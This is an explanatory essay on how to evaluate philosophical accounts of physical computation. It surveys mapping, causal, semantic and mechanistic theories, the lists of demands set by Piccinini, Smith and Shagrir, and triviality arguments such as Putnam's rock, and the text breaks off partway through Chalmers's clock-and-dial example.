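# Which Physical Systems Count as Computing: How to Judge a Theory of Physical Computation

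## What a theory of physical computation has to decide

Physical computation is the computing that actual objects do, as opposed to the abstract computation that mathematicians study. Pocket calculators and laptops compute, and in the view of many scientists, brains do too. Most people would say that a rock or a bucket of water does not. Philosophers call a theory that tries to state the difference an account of computation. Such an account has to settle which objects compute and which computation each of them performs.

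It is easier to classify a calculator as a computer and a rock as a non-computer than to explain the difference. Both change from one physical state to another under the same laws of physics. Material does not explain the difference either, since people have built working computers from gears, flowing liquid, marbles and Tinkertoys, as Maley notes in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022).

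### Abstract machines and physical ones

Theoretical computer science defines computing precisely. In the 1930s Alan Turing described what we now call a Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Mathematicians have since proved a great deal about which problems such machines can and cannot solve. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object, like a triangle or the number seven. The theorems about it hold whether or not anyone builds one, so they don't help identify which physical objects realise it.

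Maley compares the situation with number theory. Suppose someone wonders whether the number of clouds in a photograph is prime. Number theory covers primes thoroughly, but it contains no rule for where one cloud stops and the next begins. That rule has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from meteorology. Once somebody has fixed a way of counting and arrived at seventeen, number theory can be used to show that the number is prime. Similarly, the theory of computation puts firm limits on what a box on a desk can do if we already know that the box realises a certain abstract machine and which of its physical states stand for which symbols. The theory cannot be used to establish either of those things.

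Computer engineers know that the machines they build are computers because they designed them to compute. That knowledge does not carry over to objects nobody designed, such as brains, as Maley argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (2023).

### A machine with two states

Most arguments about physical computation use finite-state automata, which are abstract machines simpler than Turing's. A finite-state automaton has a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. Many automata also produce an output at each step. Some have no inputs, so their tables list only the state that follows each state.

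Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, uses an automaton that keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two states, S1 and S2, and starts in S1. (Block's printed table for the version with two inputs has the words "Odd" and "Even" the wrong way round in the row for 0; the table below has them corrected.)

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
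|---|---|---|
| 1 | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", go to S1 |
| 0 | output "Even", stay in S1 | output "Odd", stay in S2 |

Given the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the machine produces "Odd", "Odd", "Even", "Odd", and it finishes in S2, having received three 1s.

The table completely defines the machine. S1, for example, is defined only as the state from which a 1 leads to S2 and "Odd", and a 0 leads back to S1 and "Even". Block points out that a builder could realise S1 as a position of some gears and pulleys or as an electronic state. The same computation can therefore run on very different hardware. The difficulty is that a description that leaves out so much about an object may fit a great many objects.

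### Implementation

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it carries out. Philosophers and physicists usually picture it as a diagram with four corners. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a digital circuit that adds the binary numbers 01 and 10. The circuit's designers chose a high voltage to stand for 1 and a low voltage for 0.

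| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 01 and 10 | 11 |
| Circuit | low, high and high, low | high, high |

Two routes lead from the top left corner of the diagram to the top right. The first runs along the top, where we apply the rules of binary addition and get 11. The second goes down, across and up again. We set the voltages to match the two numbers, let the circuit run, then read the final voltages back as digits. When both routes give the same result, mathematicians say the diagram commutes, and the circuit has done the sum. In practice, Horsman and colleagues require only that the two results agree within a margin that suits the purpose. An engineer would also want them to agree for every other pair of numbers the circuit might receive.

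The vertical steps depend on a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states of the system to states of the computation. A mapping normally sends many physical states to one computational state. No two occurrences of a 1 in a circuit involve exactly the same voltage, so the designers might count anything between 4.5 and 5.5 volts as a 1. Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, writes the requirement in one line:

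Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x))

Here x is a physical state, F is the system's physical change, G is the computational step and Π is the mapping from physical states to computational states. Letting the system change and then applying the mapping must give the same result as applying the mapping and then taking the computational step. So physical states that map to the same computational state must lead to physical states that also map to the same computational state. If 4.6 volts and 5.4 volts both count as a 1, but in otherwise identical conditions the first leads to a 0 and the second to a 1, that grouping of voltages does not yield a computation.

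Some choices in a mapping are free. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) give the example of a switch whose "up" position stands for 0 and "down" position for 1, and add that the opposite assignment would be just as valid. This freedom hardly matters for a single switch, but how much of it to allow in general is one of the main points on which accounts of computation differ.

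### The simple mapping account

The most permissive account allows all of it. Hilary Putnam proposed the idea in the 1960s, and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* states it, a physical system performs a computation just in case:

1. there is a mapping from the states of the physical system to the states of the computation, and
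2. the changes from one physical state to another mirror the changes from one computational state to another, so that whenever the system is in a state that maps onto s1, and the computation goes from s1 to s2, the system goes into a state that maps onto s2.

A physical system, as usually described, has far more states than a computation, so defenders of the account generally let the first clause apply to groups of physical states, as with the range of voltages.

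The account is attractive because it is short, covers gears as well as transistors, and needs no notion of purpose or meaning. Its weakness is that the second clause, as it stands, concerns only what the system actually does. Block shows the consequence with a bucket of water. Someone shouts "one" at the bucket, waits, and shouts "one" again. We can pair the arrangement of the water at the first shout with S1, and the heat that the bucket gives off or absorbs at that moment with the output "Odd". We can pair the arrangement at the second shout with S2, and the heat exchanged then with "Even". The water has then gone through the table's states for two 1s, so by this standard it has been checking for odd and even numbers.

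Block argues that the pairing, made after the event, leaves out the rest of the table. If someone had shouted "zero" the first time, a real parity checker would have stayed in S1 and produced "Even", but nothing about the water ensures that it would have done the equivalent. Putnam later argued, with a more careful construction, that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton.

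A mapping can also do the computation that is credited to the device. If the procedure for loading 01 and 10 into the circuit already produced the voltages for 11, for example, the circuit would have nothing left to compute. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, suggest guarding against this by limiting the computing time that encoding and decoding may require. This is a sensible precaution, but it restricts only how hard a mapping is to apply, so a mapping as crude as the one for the bucket could still pass.

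### Computing and being simulated

Meteorologists forecast the weather by running programs that track air, heat and moisture. The machine running the program computes, but few people would say that a storm does. Scientists can simulate almost anything on a computer, including galaxies and the erosion of rock, but Maley observes that they do not explain a galaxy or a storm by the computations it performs. Neuroscientists do explain what brains do in that way. An account of physical computation should therefore distinguish the claim that a program describes a system from the claim that the system itself computes.

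The simple mapping account has trouble distinguishing systems that perform a computation from systems that a computation only describes. If a weather program is accurate, there is a mapping from states of the atmosphere to states of the program under which changes in one mirror changes in the other. This satisfies both of the account's conditions, so the account implies that the atmosphere implements the forecast. The fact that forecasts are only approximately right doesn't avoid this result, because circuits also match their computations only within a margin.

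Horsman and colleagues distinguish science from computing by what people do when the two routes through the diagram disagree. If a forecast misses a storm, meteorologists correct the program, but if a calculator gives the wrong sum, an engineer repairs the calculator. In science the physical system comes first and the description has to fit it, whereas in computing someone starts with an abstract problem and uses a physical system to find the answer. This captures the ordinary distinction well, but it means that computing requires a user of some sort. Horsman and colleagues accept this but deny that the user has to be human or even conscious. In earlier work they argued that a bacterium can fill the role.

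### The main accounts

Five families of account recur in the literature.

- The simple mapping account counts a system as computing whenever some mapping makes its changes of state match those of a computation.
- Causal and counterfactual accounts, of which Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) is a leading example, require each physical state to bring about the next reliably, and to do so for every line of the machine's table, including lines that a particular run never uses.
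- Semantic accounts hold that a system computes only if its states represent something, as the digits in a calculator represent numbers.
- The mechanistic account holds that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to process certain physical variables, such as voltage levels, by a rule that ignores what those variables are made of.
- The robust mapping account, which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini published in 2024, requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.

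These accounts are less separate than they look in a list. The semantic account, for instance, can keep the four-cornered diagram and require that only representations appear in its bottom row. Anderson and Piccinini regard their robust mapping account as compatible with Piccinini's earlier mechanistic account, but Kersten, in a review of their book titled *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* (2026), wonders whether the mechanistic account is still needed.

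### Who needs an answer

Cognitive scientists need a criterion for physical computation because many of them hold that brains literally compute. Maley's example is the noctuid moth, which hears the calls of hunting bats. The louder the call, the faster certain nerve cells fire. At low firing rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it begins to fly erratically or folds its wings. Maley takes this to be a computation because the firing rate represents how close the bat is and the moth's nervous system responds to the firing rate itself. Both Maley and anyone who disagrees need a criterion to argue from. Without one, no finding could count against the claim that the brain is a computer.

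Brains raise the second question, which computation a system performs, as well as the first. Wolpert and Korbel point out that the engineer who builds a computer decides in advance which physical states will stand for what. Nobody did this for a brain, a cell or an ant colony, so the scientist has to infer a mapping or impose one. Often infinitely many computations fit the same system.

The choice of account can also decide an argument about the mind. The centrifugal governor, a device from the age of steam, has spinning balls that rise as an engine speeds up and so adjust the steam valve. Some philosophers have offered it as an example of a system that regulates its surroundings cleverly without computing, and have suggested that brains may do the same. Horsman and colleagues reply that the governor does compute, because the engine it regulates stands in for a user. If they are right, opponents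 of the computational view lose their favourite example, though it would not follow that brains compute. Their reply depends heavily on a broad notion of a user. Maley, who requires representation, accepts that lifts, light switches and deadbolts do not compute, even though each implements a simple automaton.

Builders of unconventional computers face a more practical version of the problem. Researchers have proposed computing with DNA, chemical reactions and quantum systems, and it may not be obvious whether such a device computes or merely does something complicated. Dehghani examines a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce leaves a slowly fading wave, and the slope of the accumulated waves pushes the droplet along, so the droplet is steered by a record of where it has been. Experimenters found that shifting the timing of the bounces by half a cycle could make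 the droplet retrace its path and erase the record as it went.

The droplet and its bath can thus write, store, read and erase. Dehghani still declines to call them an autonomous computer, because memory alone is not computation and because the experimenters decided when to erase. An autonomous computer would also need a part whose own physical state selects the next operation.

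## Drawing up the list of demands

Dehghani declined to call the bouncing droplet an autonomous computer because it lacked a part he thought such a computer must have. Someone with different requirements might have called it one. Whether a theory of computation passes also depends on what the judge requires of it. Philosophers call these requirements desiderata, or demands, and have drawn up several lists of them. Shagrir (2022) points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that different lists may lead to different accounts, which could explain why an account that works well in one field fails in another.

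### Piccinini's six demands

Much of the discussion starts from six demands that Piccinini (2007) set out in *Computing Mechanisms* before presenting an early version of the mechanistic account.

| Demand | What an account should do | Piccinini's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | Make it a matter of fact whether a system performs a particular computation | Engineers and neuroscientists argue about computations by producing evidence about the system |
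| Explanation | Show how inner computations explain outward behaviour, and how running a program relates to computing in general | People normally explain what a computer does by the program it runs |
| The right things compute | Include digital computers, calculators, Turing machines and finite-state automata | These are the subject matter of computer science |
| The wrong things do not compute | Exclude planetary systems, hurricanes and digestive systems | It is at best unclear how computation could explain their behaviour |
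| Miscomputation | Explain how a system can compute a function and still give the wrong output | Designers and users put a large part of their effort into preventing such errors |
| Taxonomy | Shed light on why some kinds of computer can do more than others | Differences in capacity matter throughout computer science |

These reasons all come from Piccinini's aim of doing justice to what computer scientists do. He held that their assumptions deserve respect to the extent that the success of their science depends on them. He used the same reasoning against Putnam, who had concluded from his own argument about automata that calling the brain a computer is empty. Piccinini replied that engineers do find out which computations a machine performs by examining it, so a definition under which every machine performs every computation must be wrong. In his view, opponents could defend such a definition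 only by explaining away the engineers' practice.

This appeal to practice supports the demand that a theory account for errors better than it supports the demand for objectivity. Programmers and chip designers spend a great deal of time on errors, and a theory that made no sense of that work would be incomplete. When an engineer probes a chip to find out what it computes, facts about the chip limit the answer, but the answer may also depend on someone's decision about which voltages count as a 1.

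In their 2024 book, Anderson and Piccinini kept four demands: objectivity, explanation, miscomputation and taxonomy. Kersten reports that they set these out at the start and return to them in the last chapter. The two demands about sorting cases are no longer listed separately, although the book still aims to distinguish computing systems from all others. In an overview of the book, Anderson and Piccinini argue that familiar computers cannot by themselves define the class they belong to, just as knowledge of zebras alone cannot define the genus *Equus*, which also contains horses and donkeys. They are right, but examples can still refute a definition. An account of computing that left out calculators would be wrong, as would a definition of *Equus* that left out zebras.

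The requirement that a theory fit practice also leaves open whose practice should count. Kersten says that the 2024 book relies heavily on computer science and engineering, and wonders how well its account fits the way neuroscientists and cognitive scientists use computational models and explanations.

### Smith's three criteria

Brian Cantwell Smith, who began as a designer of programming languages, also wanted to be faithful to practice, and he came to the conclusion that no theory of computing is possible. He set three criteria:

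- The empirical criterion requires a theory to do justice to computing as it actually goes on, including how people write, maintain and use an ordinary word processor.
- The conceptual criterion requires it to explain the ideas it depends on, such as interpretation, representation and algorithm.
- The cognitive criterion requires it to provide a sound basis for the theory that the mind is a computer.

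Smith then examined seven ideas of what computing is, among them following an algorithm, processing information and manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning. According to William Rapaport's outline *Brian Cantwell Smith on "What Is Computing?"* (2010), Smith argued that a theory of computing needs complete theories of meaning and of what exists, and that none of the seven supplies the complete theory of meaning. He concluded that "computation is not a subject matter", a phrase Shagrir quotes, and that computers are not a natural kind. A natural kind is a class, such as gold or water, whose members share a nature that scientists can study.

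*An Analysis of the Criteria for Evaluating Adequate Theories of Computation* (Fresco, 2008) compares Smith's list with Piccinini's and two others, and finds Piccinini's the better guide. Fresco objects that the empirical criterion would require a theory of computation to cover everything people do with computers, including economics and even ethics. A theory of computation need not explain whatever the computer industry currently sells. Fresco also thinks that people who believe minds are computers should have to show that minds fit the best theory of computing, and that the cognitive criterion wrongly requires the theory to suit them. Smith's conclusion that there can be no theory of computing also defeats the purpose of this criterion, since it would rule out a computational theory of mind. Finally, Fresco faults Smith for omitting two requirements, that a theory explain miscomputation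 and that it clearly separate what computes from what does not.

These objections defeat the criteria at full strength, but Smith had another argument that does not depend on those criteria. A draft of the opening chapter of his *Computational Reflections* (2026) describes computers as mechanisms whose states mean something, which is also true of people and animals. If computers are a special type of meaningful mechanism, a theory of computing has to explain what makes them special, and if they are not, it should be presented as a theory of meaningful mechanisms in general. Anyone who holds a semantic account of computing has to answer this argument, but Piccinini does not, because he denies that computing requires meaning. In *The Coming of "The Age of Significance"?*, a blog post on Smith's project, he complains that Smith's view seems to count paintings and DVD players as computers.

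### Demands that are too strict

Shagrir takes Smith's despair as a warning that some lists are too strict and lead to dead ends. He first limits the task, saying that a theory of physical computation need not cover every use of the word "computation" or decide whether the universe is fundamentally a giant automaton, as the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed. The theory should say how computing is related to representation, but it need not explain representation itself.

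He then regroups Piccinini's six demands under three headings:

- Meaning is the demand to say what we mean when we call a system a computer. It covers the sorting of cases, and Shagrir places miscomputation and taxonomy here too.
- Ontology is the demand to say how far computing is objective.
- Utility is the demand to say what computational descriptions are good for, such as explaining behaviour.

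Shagrir's regrouping also changes what the demands require. To meet Piccinini's objectivity demand, an account must treat computing as a matter of fact, whereas Shagrir's version requires only a clear answer, which may be that computing depends partly on users. Shagrir thinks that computation plays a serious explanatory role, but he wants philosophers to discover this by looking at scientific theories rather than require it in advance. If two accounts sorted the cases equally well, he would allow a preference for the one that gave computation a larger explanatory role.

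This is a better way to state the demands at the outset, because an account should not be penalized for an unwelcome conclusion that is well argued. But it also makes the demands easier to satisfy. An account on which computing is wholly a matter of taste and explains nothing could meet the demands on ontology and utility just by being explicit about this. The judge must still decide afterwards how bad those answers are.

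André Curtis-Trudel would go further and stop looking for a general line between systems that compute and systems that do not. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism* (2024) compares computing with counting. The same stack of cards is one deck or fifty-two cards, depending on how we regard it, yet nobody concludes that counting is trivial or looks for a universal test of legitimate counts. We choose the count that answers our question. Curtis-Trudel suggests choosing computational descriptions the same way, by how well they serve a scientific purpose, and admits that the best argument he can give for this approach is that it avoids "questions better left unasked".

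Anderson and Piccinini reply that once someone has divided the stack into parts, the number of parts is an objective fact, whereas the mappings that make a rock compute everything capture nothing about how the rock is built or changes. They add that studying the role of computation in science and drawing the line complement each other. The reply succeeds against arbitrary mappings but is weaker against the milder suggestion that different sciences may need different lines. A judge who accepts that suggestion will give more weight to explanation and less to sorting systems into those that compute and those that don't.

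### Demands that favour one side

A list of demands can favor one kind of theory without being too strict. Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*, a discussion of Piccinini's 2015 book, recounts Piccinini's argument that the states of artificial computers have the meanings that observers give them, so a semantic account makes their computing observer-relative and violates objectivity. A list that includes objectivity in its strong form therefore rules out some semantic accounts in advance. Smith's list favors semantic accounts, since he takes meaning to be essential to computing from the start.

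In *Against computational perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo demands that a theory avoid pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes, and finds the mechanistic account particularly well equipped to meet this and the other demands. Shagrir thinks we can tolerate modest forms of pancomputationalism. He is not neutral either, because his own semantic account satisfies the weaker version of objectivity he recommends.

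So it proves little that an account meets its own author's demands, but this doesn't show that the demands are bad. A fairer check is whether the reason for a demand would persuade someone who rejects the account. The demand that an account allow for miscomputation does well on this check, because everyone in the dispute agrees that calculators sometimes give wrong answers and that this differs from not calculating at all. The strong form of objectivity does badly, because a supporter of a semantic account can accept everything Piccinini says about engineers' practice and still think that the answer depends partly on users.

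### Computing as opposed to what?

The demands about sorting require a judge to choose examples, and the choice of non-computing examples matters as much as the choice of computing ones. Shagrir shows this with two descriptions of computing that seem to contradict each other.

In 1933 the logician Kurt Gödel described the rules of a formal system as purely formal, meaning that they concern only the outward shape of formulas and not their meaning, so a machine or a person who knew no mathematics could apply them. In 1988 the neuroscientists Terrence Sejnowski and Christof Koch and the philosopher Patricia Churchland wrote that a computational explanation of the brain differs from a mechanical one because it refers to the information that the brain's signals carry. They therefore characterise computing by its concern with content, which Gödel excluded.

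According to Shagrir, Gödel and the trio of Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland were contrasting computing with different things. Gödel was contrasting it with another way of doing mathematics, through insight or ingenuity, which depends on what formulas mean. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland were thinking about the brain, and wanted to distinguish computing from processes that are merely chemical and electrical. Neither description works in the other's setting. Digestion doesn't depend on meaning any more than calculation does, so this independence cannot distinguish a laptop from a stomach. Intuition and dreaming have content, so involving content cannot distinguish calculation from them. Both descriptions can be true together, since a mathematician's insight is not a calculation that the mathematician carries out, but the unconscious brain processes that produce it may still be computations.

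Theories of physical computation need the second kind of contrast, between some physical processes and others, and this choice determines the question an account has to answer. Shagrir's example makes it plausible that meaning could mark the difference, which suits his semantic account, but it does not rule out other answers. The mechanistic account, for example, separates laptops from stomachs by whether a process depends on the particular materials involved.

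### Which things go in the "computes" class

Nobody disputes that laptops and pocket calculators compute. Piccinini's 2007 list also contains Turing machines and finite-state automata, which Shagrir would leave out because they are abstract. Fresco makes a similar point about automata, comparing them to an architect's blueprints. Leaving them out seems right for a theory of physical computation, provided that physical devices built to such designs stay on the list.

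Analog computers are harder to classify. They represent numbers by continuously varying quantities, such as the strength of a current, instead of by digits. In 2007, Piccinini treated them as a borderline case. Shagrir counts them as clear examples of computing systems, citing their long history and their relevance to the study of the brain, which he describes as no more digital than analog.

The largest dispute is over brains. Shagrir wants to include them in the class of computing systems from the start, for three reasons. The view that brains compute is deeply entrenched in neuroscience and cognitive science. The purpose of an account is to make sense of that view, not to prove it. And many people became interested in physical computation because they hoped to find out what brains and laptops have in common. If they turn out to have nothing relevant in common, we can take brains out again.

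The opposing view is that a theory of computation should help us find out whether brains compute, which it cannot do if it assumes the answer. Maley therefore looks for criteria in computers that people have actually built, both analog and digital, and then asks whether brains satisfy them. Anderson and Piccinini note that not all scientists of the mind regard cognition as computing. In *The Case Against Medium Independence*, Chirimuuta (2024) argues that most signalling in the brain is not medium independent, because how it works depends on what the signals are physically made of. If so, most of this signalling does not meet the mechanistic account's conditions for computing.

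Both sides can be right for their own purposes. It makes sense to begin with brains to find out what neuroscientists mean by "computation", but not to find out whether they are correct. When judging rival theories, it is safer not to reject a theory over whether it counts brains as computing, and to require instead that it specify what evidence would show that a brain computes.

### Which things go in the "does not compute" class

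Planetary systems, hurricanes and stomachs are the usual examples of systems that a theory should not count as computing, and Shagrir would add rocks and toasters. Almost everyone agrees that digesting is not computing, but they disagree about whether it follows that stomachs don't compute.

In his early work, Piccinini draws the contrast between systems that compute, such as laptops, and systems that perform no computations at all, such as stomachs. Chalmers draws it by asking what a system does because of its computations. He is willing to grant that a stomach implements some computation, but that computation is not why the stomach digests, whereas a supporter of the computational theory of mind holds that a brain thinks because of the computations it implements. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland likewise draw a contrast within one system, the brain, between its computational properties and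 its merely chemical and electrical ones.

Whether an account passes can depend on how the judge draws the contrast. Suppose an account implies that a stomach implements a simple automaton with a few states. The account fails if the demand is that stomachs have no computational properties, but it may pass if the demand is that digestion should not count as computation. Shagrir thinks an account need not settle this in advance, as long as it is clear about the distinction. Judges should be equally clear, or they may reject an account for something its defenders openly accept. Piccinini has since moderated his view. In 2018 work with Anderson, he accepted that a system may, in a sense, perform computations even though computing is not its function.

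### Revising the examples

The first sorting of cases does not have to be final. Shagrir compares the procedure to reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. Hurricanes start out as a clear example of something that does not compute, but they might still turn out to compute.

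One such revision concerned analog computers. Piccinini's 2007 account defined computing as processing strings of digits, which excluded analog computers and some neural networks. Fresco objected the following year that analog computing is clearly a valid type of computing. Piccinini later broadened the account to let computations operate on continuous variables as well as digits. By 2015, his list of things that any good account must include had grown to cover analog computers and both artificial and natural neural networks. Brains were therefore added to the clear cases after the theory had changed to admit them.

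The philosopher Ken Aizawa suggested another way of dealing with such cases in a comment on Piccinini's blog post. If Piccinini's theory is about the notion of computing that Turing studied, then analog computers fall outside its scope and are not counterexamples. Smith's theory is about a much broader notion, so things that Smith counts as computing need not be counterexamples to Piccinini's theory either. This is a useful warning that theorists may be arguing about different notions of computing, but if they may switch notions whenever a counterexample appears, no example can ever count against a theory. Piccinini agreed that there are several legitimate notions of computing, but he rejected the idea that whether an object is a computer of a given kind depends on how you look at it.

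For unclear cases, Piccinini borrows the philosopher David Lewis's rule of "spoils to the victor". Once an account classifies the clear cases correctly, we can accept how it classifies the rest. One of Piccinini's examples is the lookup table, which stores every answer in advance and merely retrieves it. If the best account implies that a lookup table computes, then it does, and people's doubts about this don't count against the account.

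The rule is reasonable, but it makes the boundary between clear and unclear cases very important. Piccinini's early account excluded analog computers, which was a serious fault if they were clear examples of computing but no fault if they were borderline. Anyone judging an account should therefore decide which cases are clear, and write down why, before learning what any account implies about them.

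### The order of the tests

Some tests make sense only after an account has passed others, and Piccinini's numbering does not give the order in which to apply them. His objectivity demand also combines two questions that are better asked separately: whether an account rules out arbitrary descriptions, and whether it leaves anything to the user. Shagrir notes that what makes something a toaster may depend partly on its designers and users, but there are still strict limits on what we can call a toaster. An account of computing might similarly leave something to the user and still rule out arbitrary descriptions. The tests can be applied in the following order.

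1. Ask whether the account lets anything compute everything. If it does, it gives the same verdict on every object, and the remaining tests have nothing to work on.
2. Ask how far computing is a fact and how far an observer's choice. The answer determines whether the examples in the next test have fixed answers for the account to get right.
3. Try the account on the clear cases.
4. If it admits too much, see whether a stricter condition would remove the intruders without removing calculators as well.
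5. Ask whether the account settles which computation a device performs, since a device may clearly be computing while several descriptions of its computation fit equally well.
6. Ask what the computation explains. An explanation has to cite some computation in particular, so this comes after the previous test.
7. Ask whether the device could compute wrongly. An output is wrong only in relation to the function that the device is supposed to be computing.
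8. Ask whether the account recovers the known kinds of computer. Comparing what two machines can do requires knowing what each one computes, and what it would do if it did not break down.

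## Testing whether anything can be said to compute everything

Block's bucket of water went through the states of a parity checker because he chose the mapping after the event. The first test of an account is whether this trick works for any object and any program. To apply it:

1. Write down the condition that the account places on mappings and on physical changes.
2. Pick an object that nobody takes for a computer, such as a rock, and a program that has nothing to do with it.
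3. List the states that the rock passes through over some period and the states that the program passes through, and pair them off in order.
4. Check whether the pairing meets the condition.
5. If it does, see whether success depended on anything special about the rock or the program. If it does not, look for a cheap addition to the rock that would make the pairing work.

An account fails this test if it implies that nearly every object runs nearly every program. Philosophers call this result unlimited pancomputationalism and the arguments for it triviality arguments. An account that implies only that every object performs some computation or other passes, though it may have trouble with the clear cases.

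Failing this test is serious because, if everything computes everything, it is uninformative to say that a brain performs a certain computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that complexity theory, which classifies computations by how hard they are, would no longer apply to actual machines. Many philosophers and AI researchers have thought that any system implementing the right automaton would have a mind. Chalmers points out that if a rock implements every automaton, they would have to say that the rock has a mind.

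### Putnam's construction

Putnam's argument, published in 1988 in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, applies to automata without inputs. As Chalmers recounts it, Putnam considers an arbitrary object between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven one-minute steps, the automaton goes through the sequence ABABABA.

Putnam calls an object's complete physical condition at an instant its maximal state. A rock passes through many maximal states in a minute. Putnam groups all the states from the first minute as s1, all those from the second as s2, and so on up to s7.

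| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton with two states | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Automaton with three states | P | Q | R | P | Q | R | P |

He then combines the groups so that the rock counts as being in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6. If a maps to A and b maps to B, the rock goes through ABABABA. The method doesn't depend on which automaton we choose. To make the rock run the three-state automaton in the last row, we would combine s1, s4 and s7 into P, s2 and s5 into Q, and s3 and s6 into R.

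The construction relies on four assumptions, two of which Putnam states as physical principles:

- The rock is never in the same maximal state twice. Putnam argues that every ordinary object receives electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock, which keep changing its condition. If the rock returned at 12:03 to exactly its condition at 12:00, that condition would belong to both a and b, and the mapping would break down.
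- Physical change is continuous. Putnam uses this principle to argue that each state causes the next.
- Any collection of physical states, however miscellaneous, may count as one state.
- Matching the automaton's states on a single run is enough.

Chalmers accepts the assumption that the rock never repeats a state, saying that a result about all objects that never repeat a state would still be remarkable. He also defends Putnam against the objection that a and b change with the time of day. Putnam uses the times only to pick out the physical states in each group, and the group's members do not change afterwards.

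Putnam also considered automata with inputs and outputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conclusion about these was weaker, because the mapping must respect the inputs the object really receives and the outputs it really produces. An object then implements infinitely many automata rather than all of them, namely every one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This is still damaging, because psychologists often want to know which of several methods people use to reach the same answer, and on this argument people would be using all of them.

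### Searle's wall and the warming rock

The philosopher John Searle argued for a similar conclusion more simply. In 1992 he claimed that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements has the same structure as WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s. He concluded that the wall is running WordStar, and that a bigger wall would run bigger programs. Ian Hinckfuss had earlier suggested that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might happen to match a human being's mental program for a short time.

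Searle concluded that computing depends on an observer's interpretation, which is a separate question. As an argument that everything computes everything, his example is weaker than Putnam's because he gives no method for finding the pattern. The example also shows that matching one run means little, because a word processor responds to whatever key someone presses next, while the wall's molecules would at most match one session of typing.

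The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a simpler case that is better for comparing accounts. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If its output feeds back into its input, it produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Suppose the morning sun warms a rock from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, so on the simple mapping account it implements the gate.

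### Three ways to strengthen the condition

The simple mapping account concerns only what the rock happens to do, so philosophers have proposed three kinds of stronger condition, all of which rule out the warming rock.

Counterfactual accounts add a requirement about what would have happened in other circumstances. The rock would still have had to go from temperature T to T+1 if it had been at T at some other time. The rock fails this requirement because a rock at that temperature in the evening cools down.

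Causal accounts require the earlier physical state to bring about the later one. The rock does not meet this requirement because the sun makes it warmer, not its being at T.

Dispositional accounts, which the philosopher Colin Klein defends, require a system to have a tendency to go from one state to the next, as a glass tends to break when struck. A rock at temperature T has no tendency of its own to become a degree warmer.

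These accounts can differ if the warming becomes reliable. Suppose the rock sits on a hotplate that always raises its temperature by one degree a minute, and that even temperatures stand for 0 and odd ones for 1. Whatever its temperature T, the rock would be at T+1 a minute later, so on a counterfactual account it implements the gate. Defenders of causal and dispositional accounts can still deny this, because the hotplate does the warming, but they will find it hard to deny that the rock and hotplate together implement the gate.

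Chalmers's version combines causation with reliability, and he uses it to make two objections to Putnam. The first concerns the changes the rock actually undergoes. Putnam argued that someone who knew the laws of physics and the rock's state in one minute could work out its state in the next. But he allowed this person to also know everything that would act on the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers objects that a small difference in the surroundings at 12:01 might have pushed the rock into some state outside b, so being in a did not by itself ensure that b would follow.

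His second objection resembles Block's objection about the bucket. If the automaton's table also has states C, D and E, which a run starting in A never reaches, Putnam's construction assigns them no physical states of the rock. Putnam has therefore matched only a trace, the series of states on one run, rather than the whole automaton.

Chalmers's strengthened condition deals with both problems. It requires the mapping to cover every state of the automaton. If the table takes state P to state Q, any physical state that maps to P must cause the system to enter one that maps to Q, however the system reached the first physical state. Putnam had dismissed conditions of this kind because he thought they rest on vague comparisons between the actual world and similar possible ones. Chalmers replies that his condition needs no such comparisons, because it covers all or nearly all situations in which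 the system is in a state that maps to P, much as the law of gravity covers all bodies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Jack Copeland's objection that Putnam can write down his mapping only after he knows every state that the rock and the automaton go through. But we use computers because we don't know in advance what a computation will produce. This is a good reason not to use a rock as a computer, but it concerns how people find and use mappings. Someone who thinks that computing is a fact about the object will want a condition that the object itself must meet.

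### A clock and a dial

Chalmers strengthened the condition but found that objects can still meet it too easily, because they need only a clock and a dial. A clock, in his sense, is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, as some pattern of radioactive decay might. A dial is a part with as many settings as we like that stays at whatever setting someone gives it, as marks on a rock would.

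In one automaton, states A and B lead to each other, C leads to D, D to E, and E back to C. We can assign the physical states of a rock with a clock and a dial to these states as follows.

| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | E | C | D |

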